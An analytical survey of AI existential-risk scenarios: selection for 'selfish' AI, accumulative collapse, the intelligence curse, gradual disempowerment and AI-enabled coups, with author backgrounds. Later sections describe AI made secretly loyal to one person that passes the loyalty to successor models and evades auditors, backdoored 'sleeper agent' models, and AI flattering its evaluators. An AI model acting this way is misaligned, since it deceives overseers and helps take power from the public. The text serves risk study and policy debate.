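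Hendrycks called the winning traits "selfish," by which he meant that they help an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends harm. This definition is so broad that an AI that takes over somebody's job can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restated the argument three months later, adds the example of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. An obedient tool could do either. So even if selection favours selfishness in this sense, Hendrycks needs a separate argument that it favours lying or seeking power.

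Hendrycks's historical evidence shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show AIs becoming more deceitful. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play far better, and although its reasoning is much harder to follow, it is no more deceitful than Deep Blue.

A serious objection is that people do much of the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and customers might do the same with AI. The browser example seems to support this, since Chrome won by giving users what they wanted. Hendrycks partly answers the objection in his paper. If people train an AI by rewarding answers they believe are right, and the AI knows more than they do, they may end up rewarding it for telling them what they want to hear. Dog breeders don't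 face this problem when they select against biting, because they can see whether a dog bites. People would also do less of the selecting once AI systems designed their own successors. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can recognise bad behaviour in systems more capable than themselves, which was also the difficulty in Christiano's first story.

Hendrycks also considered the objection that evolution often produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with hungry neighbours, who may later return the favour. He thought the mechanisms behind such behaviour probably wouldn't protect humans and might even backfire. An AI that does everything better than people would have little use for their favours. He accepted that global coordination could stop the competition, but it would have to be on a scale never seen before.

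Takeoff matters to this argument because selection needs a population. If one system leapt far ahead of the rest, there would be nothing to select among. Hendrycks explicitly rejected a "rapid, almost overnight, take-off" and thought it more reasonable to expect many agents to spread and improve step by step. He still thought this process could be fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations. He imagined several AI generations passing within minutes and the AI population changing radically within a year.

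### Collapse without a takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Nobody ends up in charge in this gradual scenario, whereas AI systems do in most others.

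Kasirzadeh took the word "decisive" from Toby Ord, who had defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and excluded events that are bad only in combination. She thought this definition was too narrow. Climate change, for example, comes from many carbon dioxide emissions that are each too small to change the climate alone.

She also described how each kind of catastrophe would spread. In the decisive case, all the trouble comes from one source. A superintelligence acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring factories and power plants, and nothing in the system counteracts this. In the accumulative case, many sources each directly affect only part of society, but the damage spreads because the parts depend on each other. A hospital can get through a power cut if it has a generator, but the generator needs fuel, the fuel company needs a working payment system, and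 the drivers need to believe the official announcement that the roads are open. A society can lose much of this backup without anyone noticing until the power fails.

Kasirzadeh's example, "the perfect storm MISTER," takes place in 2040. The name is an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then AI assistants run much of daily life, and each of these problems has been getting worse for years:

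- Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it very hard for people to agree on facts.
- Criminals have broken into household devices such as fridges and mirrors, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories can design new pathogens.
- Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who have learned to keep quiet.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

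Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. After years of disinformation, they don't believe what their governments tell them, so officials struggle to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become large ones. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and they drift into regional conflicts that grow into larger wars.

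This scenario doesn't need a superintelligence or any AI that wants power. It connects people worried about extinction with AI ethics researchers, two groups who had often been at odds. In a 2023 CNN interview, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his worries about extinction from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious." Kasirzadeh replied, in effect, that enough problems of the kind Gebru raised could become existential. Adamczewski had doubted in 2019 that such risks were often existential, and Kasirzadeh's paper is one of the more systematic attempts to show how they might be.

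Kasirzadeh anticipated the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She answered that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier one, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody could rebuild afterwards, and most of the disruption caused by COVID-19 was temporary. Her story ends in war and paralysis, with irreversible collapse as a possibility. To be a full account of existential catastrophe, it would need an explanation of what keeps the survivors from recovering over the following centuries.

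The hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh left the question of how much damage society can absorb to later work, so if the world gets through a bad decade, a supporter can always say that the damage hasn't reached the threshold yet. She acknowledged that the model is complex and proposed developing it with computer simulations and better monitoring. She also wanted central control of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

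### An oil state without the oil

Kasirzadeh's collapse involves an economy that no longer benefits most people. Drago and Laine asked what would happen if such an economy greatly benefited its owners.

Laine published the first part of the argument on 28 December 2024, under the name L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that outperforms humans at most work people now pay for. Laine was answering people who said money wouldn't matter once AGI existed.

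Laine argued that talent is currently hard to buy. An investor with billions still has to find a few exceptional people, often without the expertise to recognise them, and the best ones may care more about their work than about pay. AI removes these obstacles because anyone who can afford the computers can run as many copies of the best system as they like. Money then buys more than ever, while people who have only their labour to sell lose their bargaining power. They also lose the usual ways of rising from nothing, such as founding a company or making a scientific discovery. In the version he later published with Drago, children of the future explain a family's power by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

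Many readers took *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* as advice about saving money. Laine added a note saying that his main point was that AI "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans." Others disputed the claim that established wealth would always win. One reader commented that Google had more cash, data and computing power than its rivals and was still behind OpenAI and Anthropic. On Laine's argument, newcomers beat rich companies because talent is scarce and money can't reliably buy it, and he expected that to change. This answers the objection, but it assumes that rich and poor companies would get equally good use out of the same AI, which is far from obvious.

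In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series published in April, Drago and Laine (2025) built their argument around incentives. They began with a large company that has many junior staff and a few senior managers. When AI can do entry-level work for $10,000 a year, the company first stops hiring graduates. During the next downturn, it lays off its junior staff. As AI improves, the cuts move up the hierarchy, until in some firms the board replaces the chief executive. Most of these decisions are small, and competition pushes companies to make them.

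The next step is an analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by taxes on its workers has a selfish reason to provide schools, roads and honest courts, because they increase what it can tax. Oil revenue doesn't depend on whether citizens can read, so a government funded by oil only has to get it to a port. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

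Drago and Laine thought AI would give every government this kind of income. States would depend on taxes from AI companies, which would sell mostly to each other and to states. Companies and governments would have no economic reason to educate, employ or look after ordinary people. "Gradual Disempowerment," published three months earlier, makes a similar point about states.

Drago and Laine suggested watching for the intelligence curse by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. They argued that a rich country would be in trouble if its dependence on AI companies approached those levels.

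Drago and Laine argued that the curse of AI could be worse than that of oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and even the most neglectful oil state needs human soldiers and officials. AI might not run out, and it could replace those workers. Drago and Laine also rejected the reassurance that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but someone would still need a reason to pay for the schools.

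They cited an older precedent for technology changing who matters. Bronze was scarce in the Bronze Age, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and by their account power spread and inequality fell.

### Norway and Oman

The best objection to the analogy is that the resource curse has exceptions. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. In 1971 Oman was a very poor autocracy where 159 of every thousand children born died young, but by 2010 only 9 did. Equatorial Guinea, also an autocracy with similar resource income per person, did far worse, so oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

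Drago and Laine replied to each case. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and research suggests that other countries that were fairly democratic before they found oil avoided the political damage. Autocracies such as Oman built welfare states because their rulers feared revolt, and Drago and Laine expected AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that fear.

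The reply about Oman is fairly convincing if the technology works as Drago and Laine expect. The reply about Norway may weaken their argument, because most of the rich countries developing AI are also established democracies and, on this evidence, should escape the curse. Drago and Laine answered that institutions like Norway's are rarer than people think and that freedom had been declining worldwide for 19 years. They could add that oil never made Norwegian workers, soldiers and officials unnecessary. No country has yet tried to stay democratic without needing its citizens for anything, so the history of oil can't show whether one could.

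Redistribution is the obvious remedy. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sorted the main proposals for sharing the gains, but set aside how states would raise the money. Drago and Laine worried that governments might no longer want to redistribute the gains. They doubted that a country could tax its AI companies heavily while competing with countries that didn't, and they put more hope in technology that keeps people useful, such as AI that improves human work instead of replacing it.

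Kaczynski's second case, an elite that no longer needs other people's work, would be enough to cause all this, even if AI never disobeyed anyone. A very fast takeoff might put a single company or country in control and end the competition that drives the curse. Drago and Laine thought this less likely than some forecasters did. They expected progress to be continuous and to accelerate gradually, with a shortage of capable robots holding back the physical economy. "Because we expect slower AI takeoff, we expect a more multipolar outcome," they wrote in a footnote. The common explanation rests on this inference, which few of the other scenario writers had stated so directly. The curse could still survive a fast takeoff, because a single ruler with a monopoly on AI would need the public even less. Drago and Laine feared that people would have no recourse if that ruler were corrupt.

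### Backgrounds and earlier views

All four authors count as newcomers on a narrow reading of their public work, but "newcomer from governance and policy" describes the group poorly.

Hendrycks trained in computer science at Berkeley. He and Mantas Mazeika published a paper on existential risk for AI researchers in June 2022, nine months before his paper on evolution. But he had been publishing on the reliability of machine-learning systems since 2016, and anyone who counts that as work on catastrophic risk would call him an insider. He noted that the evolution paper was unusual for him because he normally wrote for empirical AI researchers. Nothing in that paper suggests that he had once expected the overnight takeoff he rejected.

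Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, came from the philosophy and ethics of AI, and had also written about how governments use online advertising. Of the four, she is probably the closest to the label. She doesn't seem to have come to the subject through the earlier scenarios, since her long reference list includes neither Christiano's 2019 post nor anything by Critch. In December 2021 she was one of many authors of a report on the social risks of language models. Her 2024 paper cites that report as an example of writing that separates social risks from existential ones, a separation she had come to oppose. If she changed her mind, it was about how to classify risks. She didn't forecast takeoff in the paper, and she described the time axis on her diagram of the two hypotheses as purely illustrative, though her story assumes that no superintelligence has transformed the world by 2040.

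Laine had written about an economy without people in "A Disneyland Without Children," a 2023 essay on his blog. He had also done technical work, as first author of a 2024 test of how much language models know about themselves and their situation. A September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, introduces Drago as co-founder of Workshop Labs, a start-up that emphasises privacy. The episode came out five months after the essay series, so it shows what he did next more than his earlier background.

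In the series, Drago and Laine share a view of takeoff that Laine seems to have held for at least a little longer. In the discussion of Laine's December essay, someone who appears to be Laine told a critic that they disagree partly because the critic expects "more singleton-like scenarios than I do."

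## The authors of "Gradual Disempowerment", 2025

On 28 January 2025, three months before Drago and Laine's series appeared, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, which made a related argument about society as a whole. They argued that small improvements in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In July they presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field. ICML uses the label "position" for papers that defend a view instead of reporting new results.

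### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues asked why economies, states and cultures mostly produce things that people want. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people to function, and soldiers, tax clerks and newspaper writers can all refuse, leave or do the job badly. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

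AI that replaces human work weakens both kinds. A clerk who has been replaced can't refuse an order. Consumer choice also depends on having money, which most people get from wages.

AI may also make existing faults worse, because it pursues whatever an institution already rewards. David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, gave the example of clickbait in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Viewers regret the time they spend watching it and its makers know what they are doing, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Giving every video maker a perfectly obedient AI wouldn't change that incentive.

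Duvenaud thought that the trouble of employing people could outweigh the gain, though he accepted the principle behind economists' frequent objection that people will always find work. Even if machines are better at everything, it can be profitable to hire humans for the tasks where the machines' advantage is smallest, because this frees the machines for other things. But firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. Duvenaud expected adults to end up in a similar position, so that letting a human surgeon operate would look as reckless as letting a child do it. This could happen even if everyone were fond of humans and wanted them to keep their jobs.

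### A state that no longer lives on wages

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a government that relies on taxing workers has good financial reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. As an invented example, suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If a wave of strikes wipes out a tenth of that income, the government loses 6% of its revenue, which is a crisis. If better schools raise wages by a tenth, it gains 6%.

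Now suppose AI does most of the work. Wages and workers' spending supply 5% of revenue, and five AI companies supply 60% in equal shares. The same strikes cost the government 0.5% of its revenue, and the same improvement in schools earns it 0.5%. If one company moves abroad, the government loses 12%, so ministers who care only about the budget will listen to the companies.

Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to one that lives on oil revenue, as Drago and Laine later did. If machines also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a government can ignore protests that would once have brought it down. People can still vote, but they have less to bargain with between elections.

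Duvenaud thought governments might even come to see citizens as a nuisance. If people's only income is a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, they can get richer mainly by campaigning for a larger payment. Politics then becomes a full-time contest over money, and governments are more stable if they limit their citizens' influence. He thought Western states had treated people well for the last two or three centuries because free and educated people were the best source of growth.

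Changes in culture then make it harder for people to object. Duvenaud credited this part of the paper to its first author, Jan Kulveit. It treats songs, customs and beliefs as things that spread by being copied, whether or not they are good for the people who copy them. In the past, a group with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to shrink or lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he said believed in neither violence nor sex. He thought that wealth and a shared global culture had already weakened this check, and mentioned that Robin Hanson shares this worry.

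AI systems can also produce culture and pass it on to each other without human involvement, and people will get more of their own ideas from conversations with machines. Some of these ideas may go against human interests. For example, Duvenaud imagined the public coming to see looking after "legacy" humans as a waste of resources that could support millions of more sympathetic artificial beings. If that attitude spreads, governments will find it easier to cut the payments people live on. People will then have less to spend, and firms will have even less reason to make things for them.

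When one of these systems fails, the usual remedy is to rely more on another. For example, when the economy stops paying people, voters ask the state to redistribute. Kulveit and colleagues warned that this shifts the burden to a state that no longer depends on people either. In the worst case, humans would no longer control enough resources to survive. They suggested measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and studying how to align whole societies, but they didn't claim to have a plan that would work.

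### How slow does it have to be?

The argument doesn't require a jump in AI abilities, and the authors contrasted their scenario with abrupt takeovers. The argument could still fail if a jump happened, as Kulveit acknowledged the following month in a post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He called the risk from sudden jumps "real and unacceptably high," and agreed that gradual disempowerment matters most if people don't lose control rapidly first.

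One of Kulveit's main arguments also depends on gradual progress. Many alignment researchers told him that aligned superintelligence would either solve the problem or never exist. Kulveit asked in reply how anyone would come to have a superintelligence aligned to them. A large company or a government would probably build it, after years in which weaker AI had changed those institutions and made people less important to them. The system would then serve an organisation that had drifted from human interests, even if its engineers had done their job well.

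That reply holds only if the transition takes years, and even continuous progress could take only months. Tax systems, schools and constitutions change much more slowly. If the transition lasted 18 months, many countries wouldn't hold an election during it. This scenario depends more heavily than most of those described so far on a takeoff that is long as well as continuous. Critch, by contrast, described versions of the production web that unfold at different speeds.

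The authors didn't present the slow route as the only one. In the interview, Duvenaud said he thought the most likely course was a period of gradual disempowerment, perhaps until much of the military is automated, followed by a faster loss of control such as a coup. In the paper, they argued that something similar could happen without that final step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and took a similar view. He thought other disasters might come earlier and faster, but that humanity would still face this one if it survived them, and he knew of no good solution.

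### Would an honest AI warn people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems do what their users want. The strongest objection starts from this premise. A user could ask such a system where society is heading. If it predicted that humans would lose all influence, the user could ask how to prevent this, and the system would help. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one sceptic doubted that total disempowerment was plausible if developers could align each AI system at little extra cost. The sceptic credited this point to Christiano, who had made it in his argument with Critch over the production web.

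Duvenaud called good advice the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons why it might not be enough. The first is that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate. Governments have watched a world war approach and made it more likely by trying to prevent it. Companies grow more bureaucratic with age, even though everyone involved knows this happens. Aligned AI would help people cooperate, but it would also help firms and states compete, and he didn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

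His second reason is that officials might have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted version. No government wants a chatbot that helps terrorists build bombs, and few would tolerate one that is very good at organising protests against them. One defender of the paper imagined asking the restricted version for help. It confirms that the user is on course to be disempowered and that the government needs radical reform, but says the law doesn't allow it to help with that and offers some mental health advice.

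Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that users want conflicting things, including not to cause trouble and not to think too hard about their beliefs. An AI that respects those wishes is obeying its user, even if the user ends up miserable or dead. Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to what people would want after careful thought, but it would then be trying to make them wiser, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them in charge.

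One answer was that not everyone has to follow good advice. If only 1% of people did, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future, but that would be a one-time loss. Those people could keep the rest and help others catch up.

Commenters on Mowshowitz's post also disagreed about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people understand and correct it. One argued that current technical plans were necessary but insufficient, since nobody knows what to do once they succeed. Another replied that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem corrigibility should address. Corrigibility might address it, but someone still has to choose to build corrigible systems and give the public access to them.

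The reply about restricted AI seems the most concrete of these, because companies already decide what their systems will refuse to do. But if officials have AI that obeys them fully, some humans are still in control, which is awkward for the paper.

### Shell games

Economists and political scientists tended to tell Kulveit that some other institution would step in. When he described people losing their wages, they said the state would redistribute. When he said the state might stop caring about people it didn't need, they said democratic culture would prevent that. When he raised cultural drift, they suggested an economic or political remedy.

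Kulveit called this a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. He found each answer reasonable by itself, but he thought they fail together because each depends on the other institutions still working, and the loss of human usefulness affects all of them at once.

The paper explains the failure of each system partly by the failure of the others, which a critic could also call circular. That isn't quite fair, because the original cause, machines replacing people, comes from outside the circle. But the argument does require that institutions treat people well in large part because they depend on human work. If law, habit and affection are the main reasons instead, institutions can safely rely on each other. Nobody knows how much each reason matters, because every existing institution has had all of them at once.

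In the same post, Kulveit described a "flinch," in which intelligent people follow the argument and then change the subject to technical details or a more familiar danger. His example was "Machines of Loving Grace," by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The essay is detailed about curing diseases but vague about how people will live once the present economy stops making sense. Kulveit suspected incentives were partly responsible for the flinch. AI companies wrote their plans with technical risks and the abuse of power in mind, and he guessed fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously.

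One reader, who found similar arguments important and couldn't refute them, recognised the impulse. This reader felt tempted to dismiss the problem because they had many ideas for technical alignment work and none for this. Still, the explanation can't show that the argument is right, since people also change the subject when an argument is weak. Kulveit called the post subjective and said his co-authors hadn't agreed to it.

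### One danger or several?

The longest criticism in the LessWrong discussion was that the paper describes a concentration of power and calls it the disempowerment of everyone. The critic argued that shareholders rarely understand the companies they own, yet they get the profits, so if AI runs the companies, the natural result is a few very rich owners. The critic couldn't see how those owners would lose power as well, or why, if everyone were starving while society built gold statues of AI gods, no politician would win an election by promising to stop. The critic asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with machines whose values no human shares.

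One of the paper's authors replied that much of this was right and that the paper hadn't said enough about takeovers. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment largely because it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between laboratories does. The critic had assumed, among other things, that AI systems would have no rights, which the author expected to be the most important assumption and the first to fail. If AI systems can own property, the human share of the world's wealth could shrink greatly through ordinary trade, without any confiscation.

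*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a later response, makes the criticism more systematic. Its author had not heard of any version of the scenario that meets three conditions:

- it doesn't depend crucially on misaligned AI;
- all humans lose power, instead of a few gaining it;
- it is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at misalignment and the concentration of power, but not an important separate risk. The author made a partial exception for AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, and compared this case to the slow decline in Christiano's 2019 post.

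The paper's side replied that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, gradual disempowerment can still happen. If it means that an AI brings about what humanity would want after full reflection, the scenario is impossible, but only by definition.

The two sides also disagreed about ownership. Critics suggested that people could share in the growth through taxes on AI or through index funds, which hold a small part of every large listed company. Defenders doubted that a fund could track an economy changing so radically. If most of the growth happened in new private firms, for instance, an ordinary saver's fund would miss it.

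The paper makes a stronger case that most people could lose their influence than that everyone could. For everyone to lose it, the owners would also have to lose control, most likely because of AI property rights, misalignment, or competition so fierce that it keeps owners from enjoying what they own. Critch gave the last explanation, and it met the same resistance in 2021. It may not matter much to the people who lose everything whether a handful of shareholders remain in charge.

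### Jan Kulveit

Kulveit trained as a physicist and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In December 2018 he published "Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment," a post that treats a human mind as a collection of parts with different aims. "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared six years and one month later, so he counts as an insider, and would still count as one with a six-year cutoff.

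He had set out his view of takeoff by June 2022 in *Continuity Assumptions*, which argued that most disagreements about AI strategy follow from whether people expect smooth change or jumps. Someone who assumes a jump in one important quantity tends to assume jumps in others, and soon thinks in terms of a few sharply different kinds of system. He himself expected that "things will get weird before getting extremely weird," including in politics. Expecting continuity can mean expecting a stranger world, because people who expect a sudden takeoff usually imagine it happening in a world much like today's.

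He did not think continuity made the future safe. In the same post he considered worlds in which people successfully align AI with the confused morality of the early 21st century and so fill the universe with things of little moral value. That month he told Yudkowsky that he saw mostly smooth change where Yudkowsky saw sharp boundaries, and that developers with good enough oversight could slow down before reaching the abyss.

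That June, Kulveit also announced a new research group at Charles University in Prague, called Alignment of Complex Systems. In the announcement, the group criticised the plan of aligning the first powerful AI with its makers and trusting it to sort out everything else, including politics. The group expected the problems of aligning AI systems, people and institutions to interact strongly, and mentioned ecosystems of AI services like those Drexler had described. The 2025 paper develops this idea at length.

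Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) came closer still in *The self-unalignment problem*, where they wrote that alignment is a relation between two things and so depends on the human side as well as the machine. If a person has conflicting wishes, or a society's members want different things, it isn't clear what an AI that does what they want should do. Rose Hadshar later co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups."

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, someone who appears to be Kulveit recalled talking to Christiano "many years ago" about Christiano's proposal that developers could use AI to help people think, train a better AI on the result, and repeat the process. The commenter thought that a bundle of conflicting values put through this process could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere terrible.

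By February 2025, Kulveit had been discussing the risks in the paper for about a year and a half, since around mid-2023. He had believed in continuous progress for at least a year before that. No earlier dated text shows him expecting a sudden takeoff, so he fits the pattern of an insider who held a gradual view before he wrote the scenario. His record is shorter than Christiano's, beginning less than three years before the paper.

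### David Duvenaud

Duvenaud came from mainstream machine learning. He earned a doctorate at Cambridge in 2014 and was best known for work on neural networks that represent continuous change over time. In 2025 Forethought's *Politics and Power Post Automation* described him as an associate professor at the University of Toronto who had recently finished an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

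His public work on catastrophic risk seems to have begun there. In January 2024, a year before "Gradual Disempowerment," he and many co-authors published "Sleeper Agents," which found that language models could keep deliberately planted harmful behaviour through standard safety training. He was therefore very much a newcomer to the subject, though a technical one.

Duvenaud took up the new subject while still working on misalignment. Filan interviewed him at a workshop in October 2024, about three months before the paper came out, and published the interview the following March. In it, Duvenaud discussed tests of whether AI models could sabotage the people overseeing them, and then the difficulties humans would face, even with aligned AI, in a society that no longer needed them.

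According to Wiblin's summary of the August 2025 interview, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. We can infer little about takeoff speed from a forecast that covers 75 years. He also expects gradual disempowerment to lead to a faster loss of control, which is more informative, but he said so after the paper came out, and there is no earlier statement to compare it with.

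Duvenaud has since spent much of his time on what comes after AGI. He organised a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria." In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* in December, he discussed how property rights might erode and why aligned AI might become unpopular.

### Douglas, Ammann, Turan and Krueger

The paper lists Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, as joint lead author with Kulveit. In 2024 he was first author of a technical paper on the limits of agents that language models simulate. He appears to be a newcomer, but too little public material exists to say much about his earlier views.

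Nora Ammann worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and was affiliated with Kulveit's group. She had co-founded PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers who study biological and social systems into AI alignment. Its first fellowship ran in 2022, less than three years before the paper, though she may have entered the field earlier. The paper fits the programme's premise that studying living things and societies can teach people about AI.

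Deger Turan was chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus and had led the AI Objectives Institute. Peter Eckersley founded the institute partly to study whether ideas from AI alignment also apply to markets and other institutions, which can pursue goals nobody wants. Turan would therefore have been familiar with the idea of an economy drifting away from human interests, whatever he thought about takeoff.

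None of these three had made a well-known forecast of takeoff before the paper. David Krueger, the remaining author, had the longest connection to the older scenarios, through his 2020 report with Critch. No dated statement shows that any of the six gave up a belief in sudden takeoff before writing the paper.

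## The authors of "AI-Enabled Coups", 2025

On 15 April 2025, eleven weeks after "Gradual Disempowerment," Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described almost the opposite danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, someone deliberately takes power using AI that follows their instructions. Forethought is a research organisation that hopes to succeed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The paper is about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

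### Why a coup takes so many people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan first asked how people stage a coup without AI. Davidson drew mostly on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the commanders together, tell them everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way if the rest don't know what their comrades think and stay in barracks.

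The same expectations protect mature democracies. An American officer who assumes that other officers will obey the Constitution has no reason to join a plot. Winning over the army isn't enough, because the new rulers need the rest of society to keep working. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after widespread discontent.

Elected leaders can also remove the checks on their own power one at a time, which some scholars call an executive coup. Davidson's example was Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. The leader still needs judges, legislators and officials who go along with each step, and a cause that keeps them loyal.

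### Machines in place of supporters

The simplest way to do without these people is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The head of state can order them to clear a protest without worrying that they will refuse, as human troops might. Davidson thought it could be enough if 10% of the robots were loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

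A president might not have to hide an army of robots loyal only to him. He is commander-in-chief, and military drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it. Davidson thought such an army would go against the spirit of the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out.

A company executive has no such authority and would need secrecy. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass this loyalty on to the next, until secretly loyal systems were designing military equipment. Conspirators usually have to recruit people who may talk, but this executive might not need to tell anyone. The "Sleeper Agents" paper, which Duvenaud co-wrote, had already demonstrated a simple version of this kind of hiding by an AI system.

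Davidson saw serious obstacles to this plan. Somebody might examine a surviving old copy of the model five years later with better tools. An army also uses hundreds of kinds of equipment with specialised software, and already looks for foreign spies. It might be very hard for one AI to keep secret control of everything it had helped design.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the best AI. If everyone had equally good systems, they could keep each other in check, but a few executives or officials might control millions of copies of a system that nobody else can use. This small group could use it to hack the army's robots or build weapons. Raising a private army used to take years and a large workforce, so somebody would have noticed. In another of the report's scenarios, a government tries to break up an industrial giant. The chief executive has the company's robots manufacture thousands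 of tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital.

A third scenario shows how these methods reinforce each other. It begins in 2030 with Project Prometheus, a government programme that merges all advanced American AI development. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems plant a loyalty to him in every later system. Outside inspectors find nothing because their technology is too far behind. When the president moves towards war, combat robots surround the White House on the director's orders.

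Forethought recommended training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to plant hidden loyalties, letting independent auditors inspect them, and buying military AI from several suppliers. It also recommended that no single person command enough machines to stage a coup. Filan was uneasy about systems that always follow the law, since the founders of the United States broke it. Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty. If California illegally declared independence today, soldiers and officials would have to decide what to do. If the army were automated, somebody would already have made part of that decision, perhaps without thinking about it.

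### Coups and AI takeover

Davidson and his co-authors thought that a coup like this and an AI takeover would look much alike. In both, people deploy powerful AI systems throughout the economy and the military, and those systems, which may conceal whom or what they serve, eventually use force. The difference is whether the systems' goals come from a human or from a training process that went wrong. The same protections therefore help against both, including audits for hidden goals, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security that even senior staff can't bypass.

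When the report came out, Davidson called the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. In the interview with Filan, he ranked it second in importance, though he thought extra work on coups might do more good than extra work on AI takeover because so few people were doing it. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up." He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president might try.

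He ranked terrorism with AI-designed diseases lower because very few people want to kill everyone, and society can keep dangerous systems away from most of those who do. Many people want more power, and some of them already run AI companies and governments.

One objection to treating coups and AI takeover as separate dangers is that a leader who uses AI to seize power makes AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose him, so he can't use them to supervise the AI, and he has to trust it with his army. Davidson accepted much of this. A president who knows that his AI is misaligned won't give it control of weapons, but one who wrongly believes it is loyal may do so, and "then he will be laying the groundwork for AI takeover." Davidson still saw a risk of a coup, because the president would overthrow the constitution before losing power himself.

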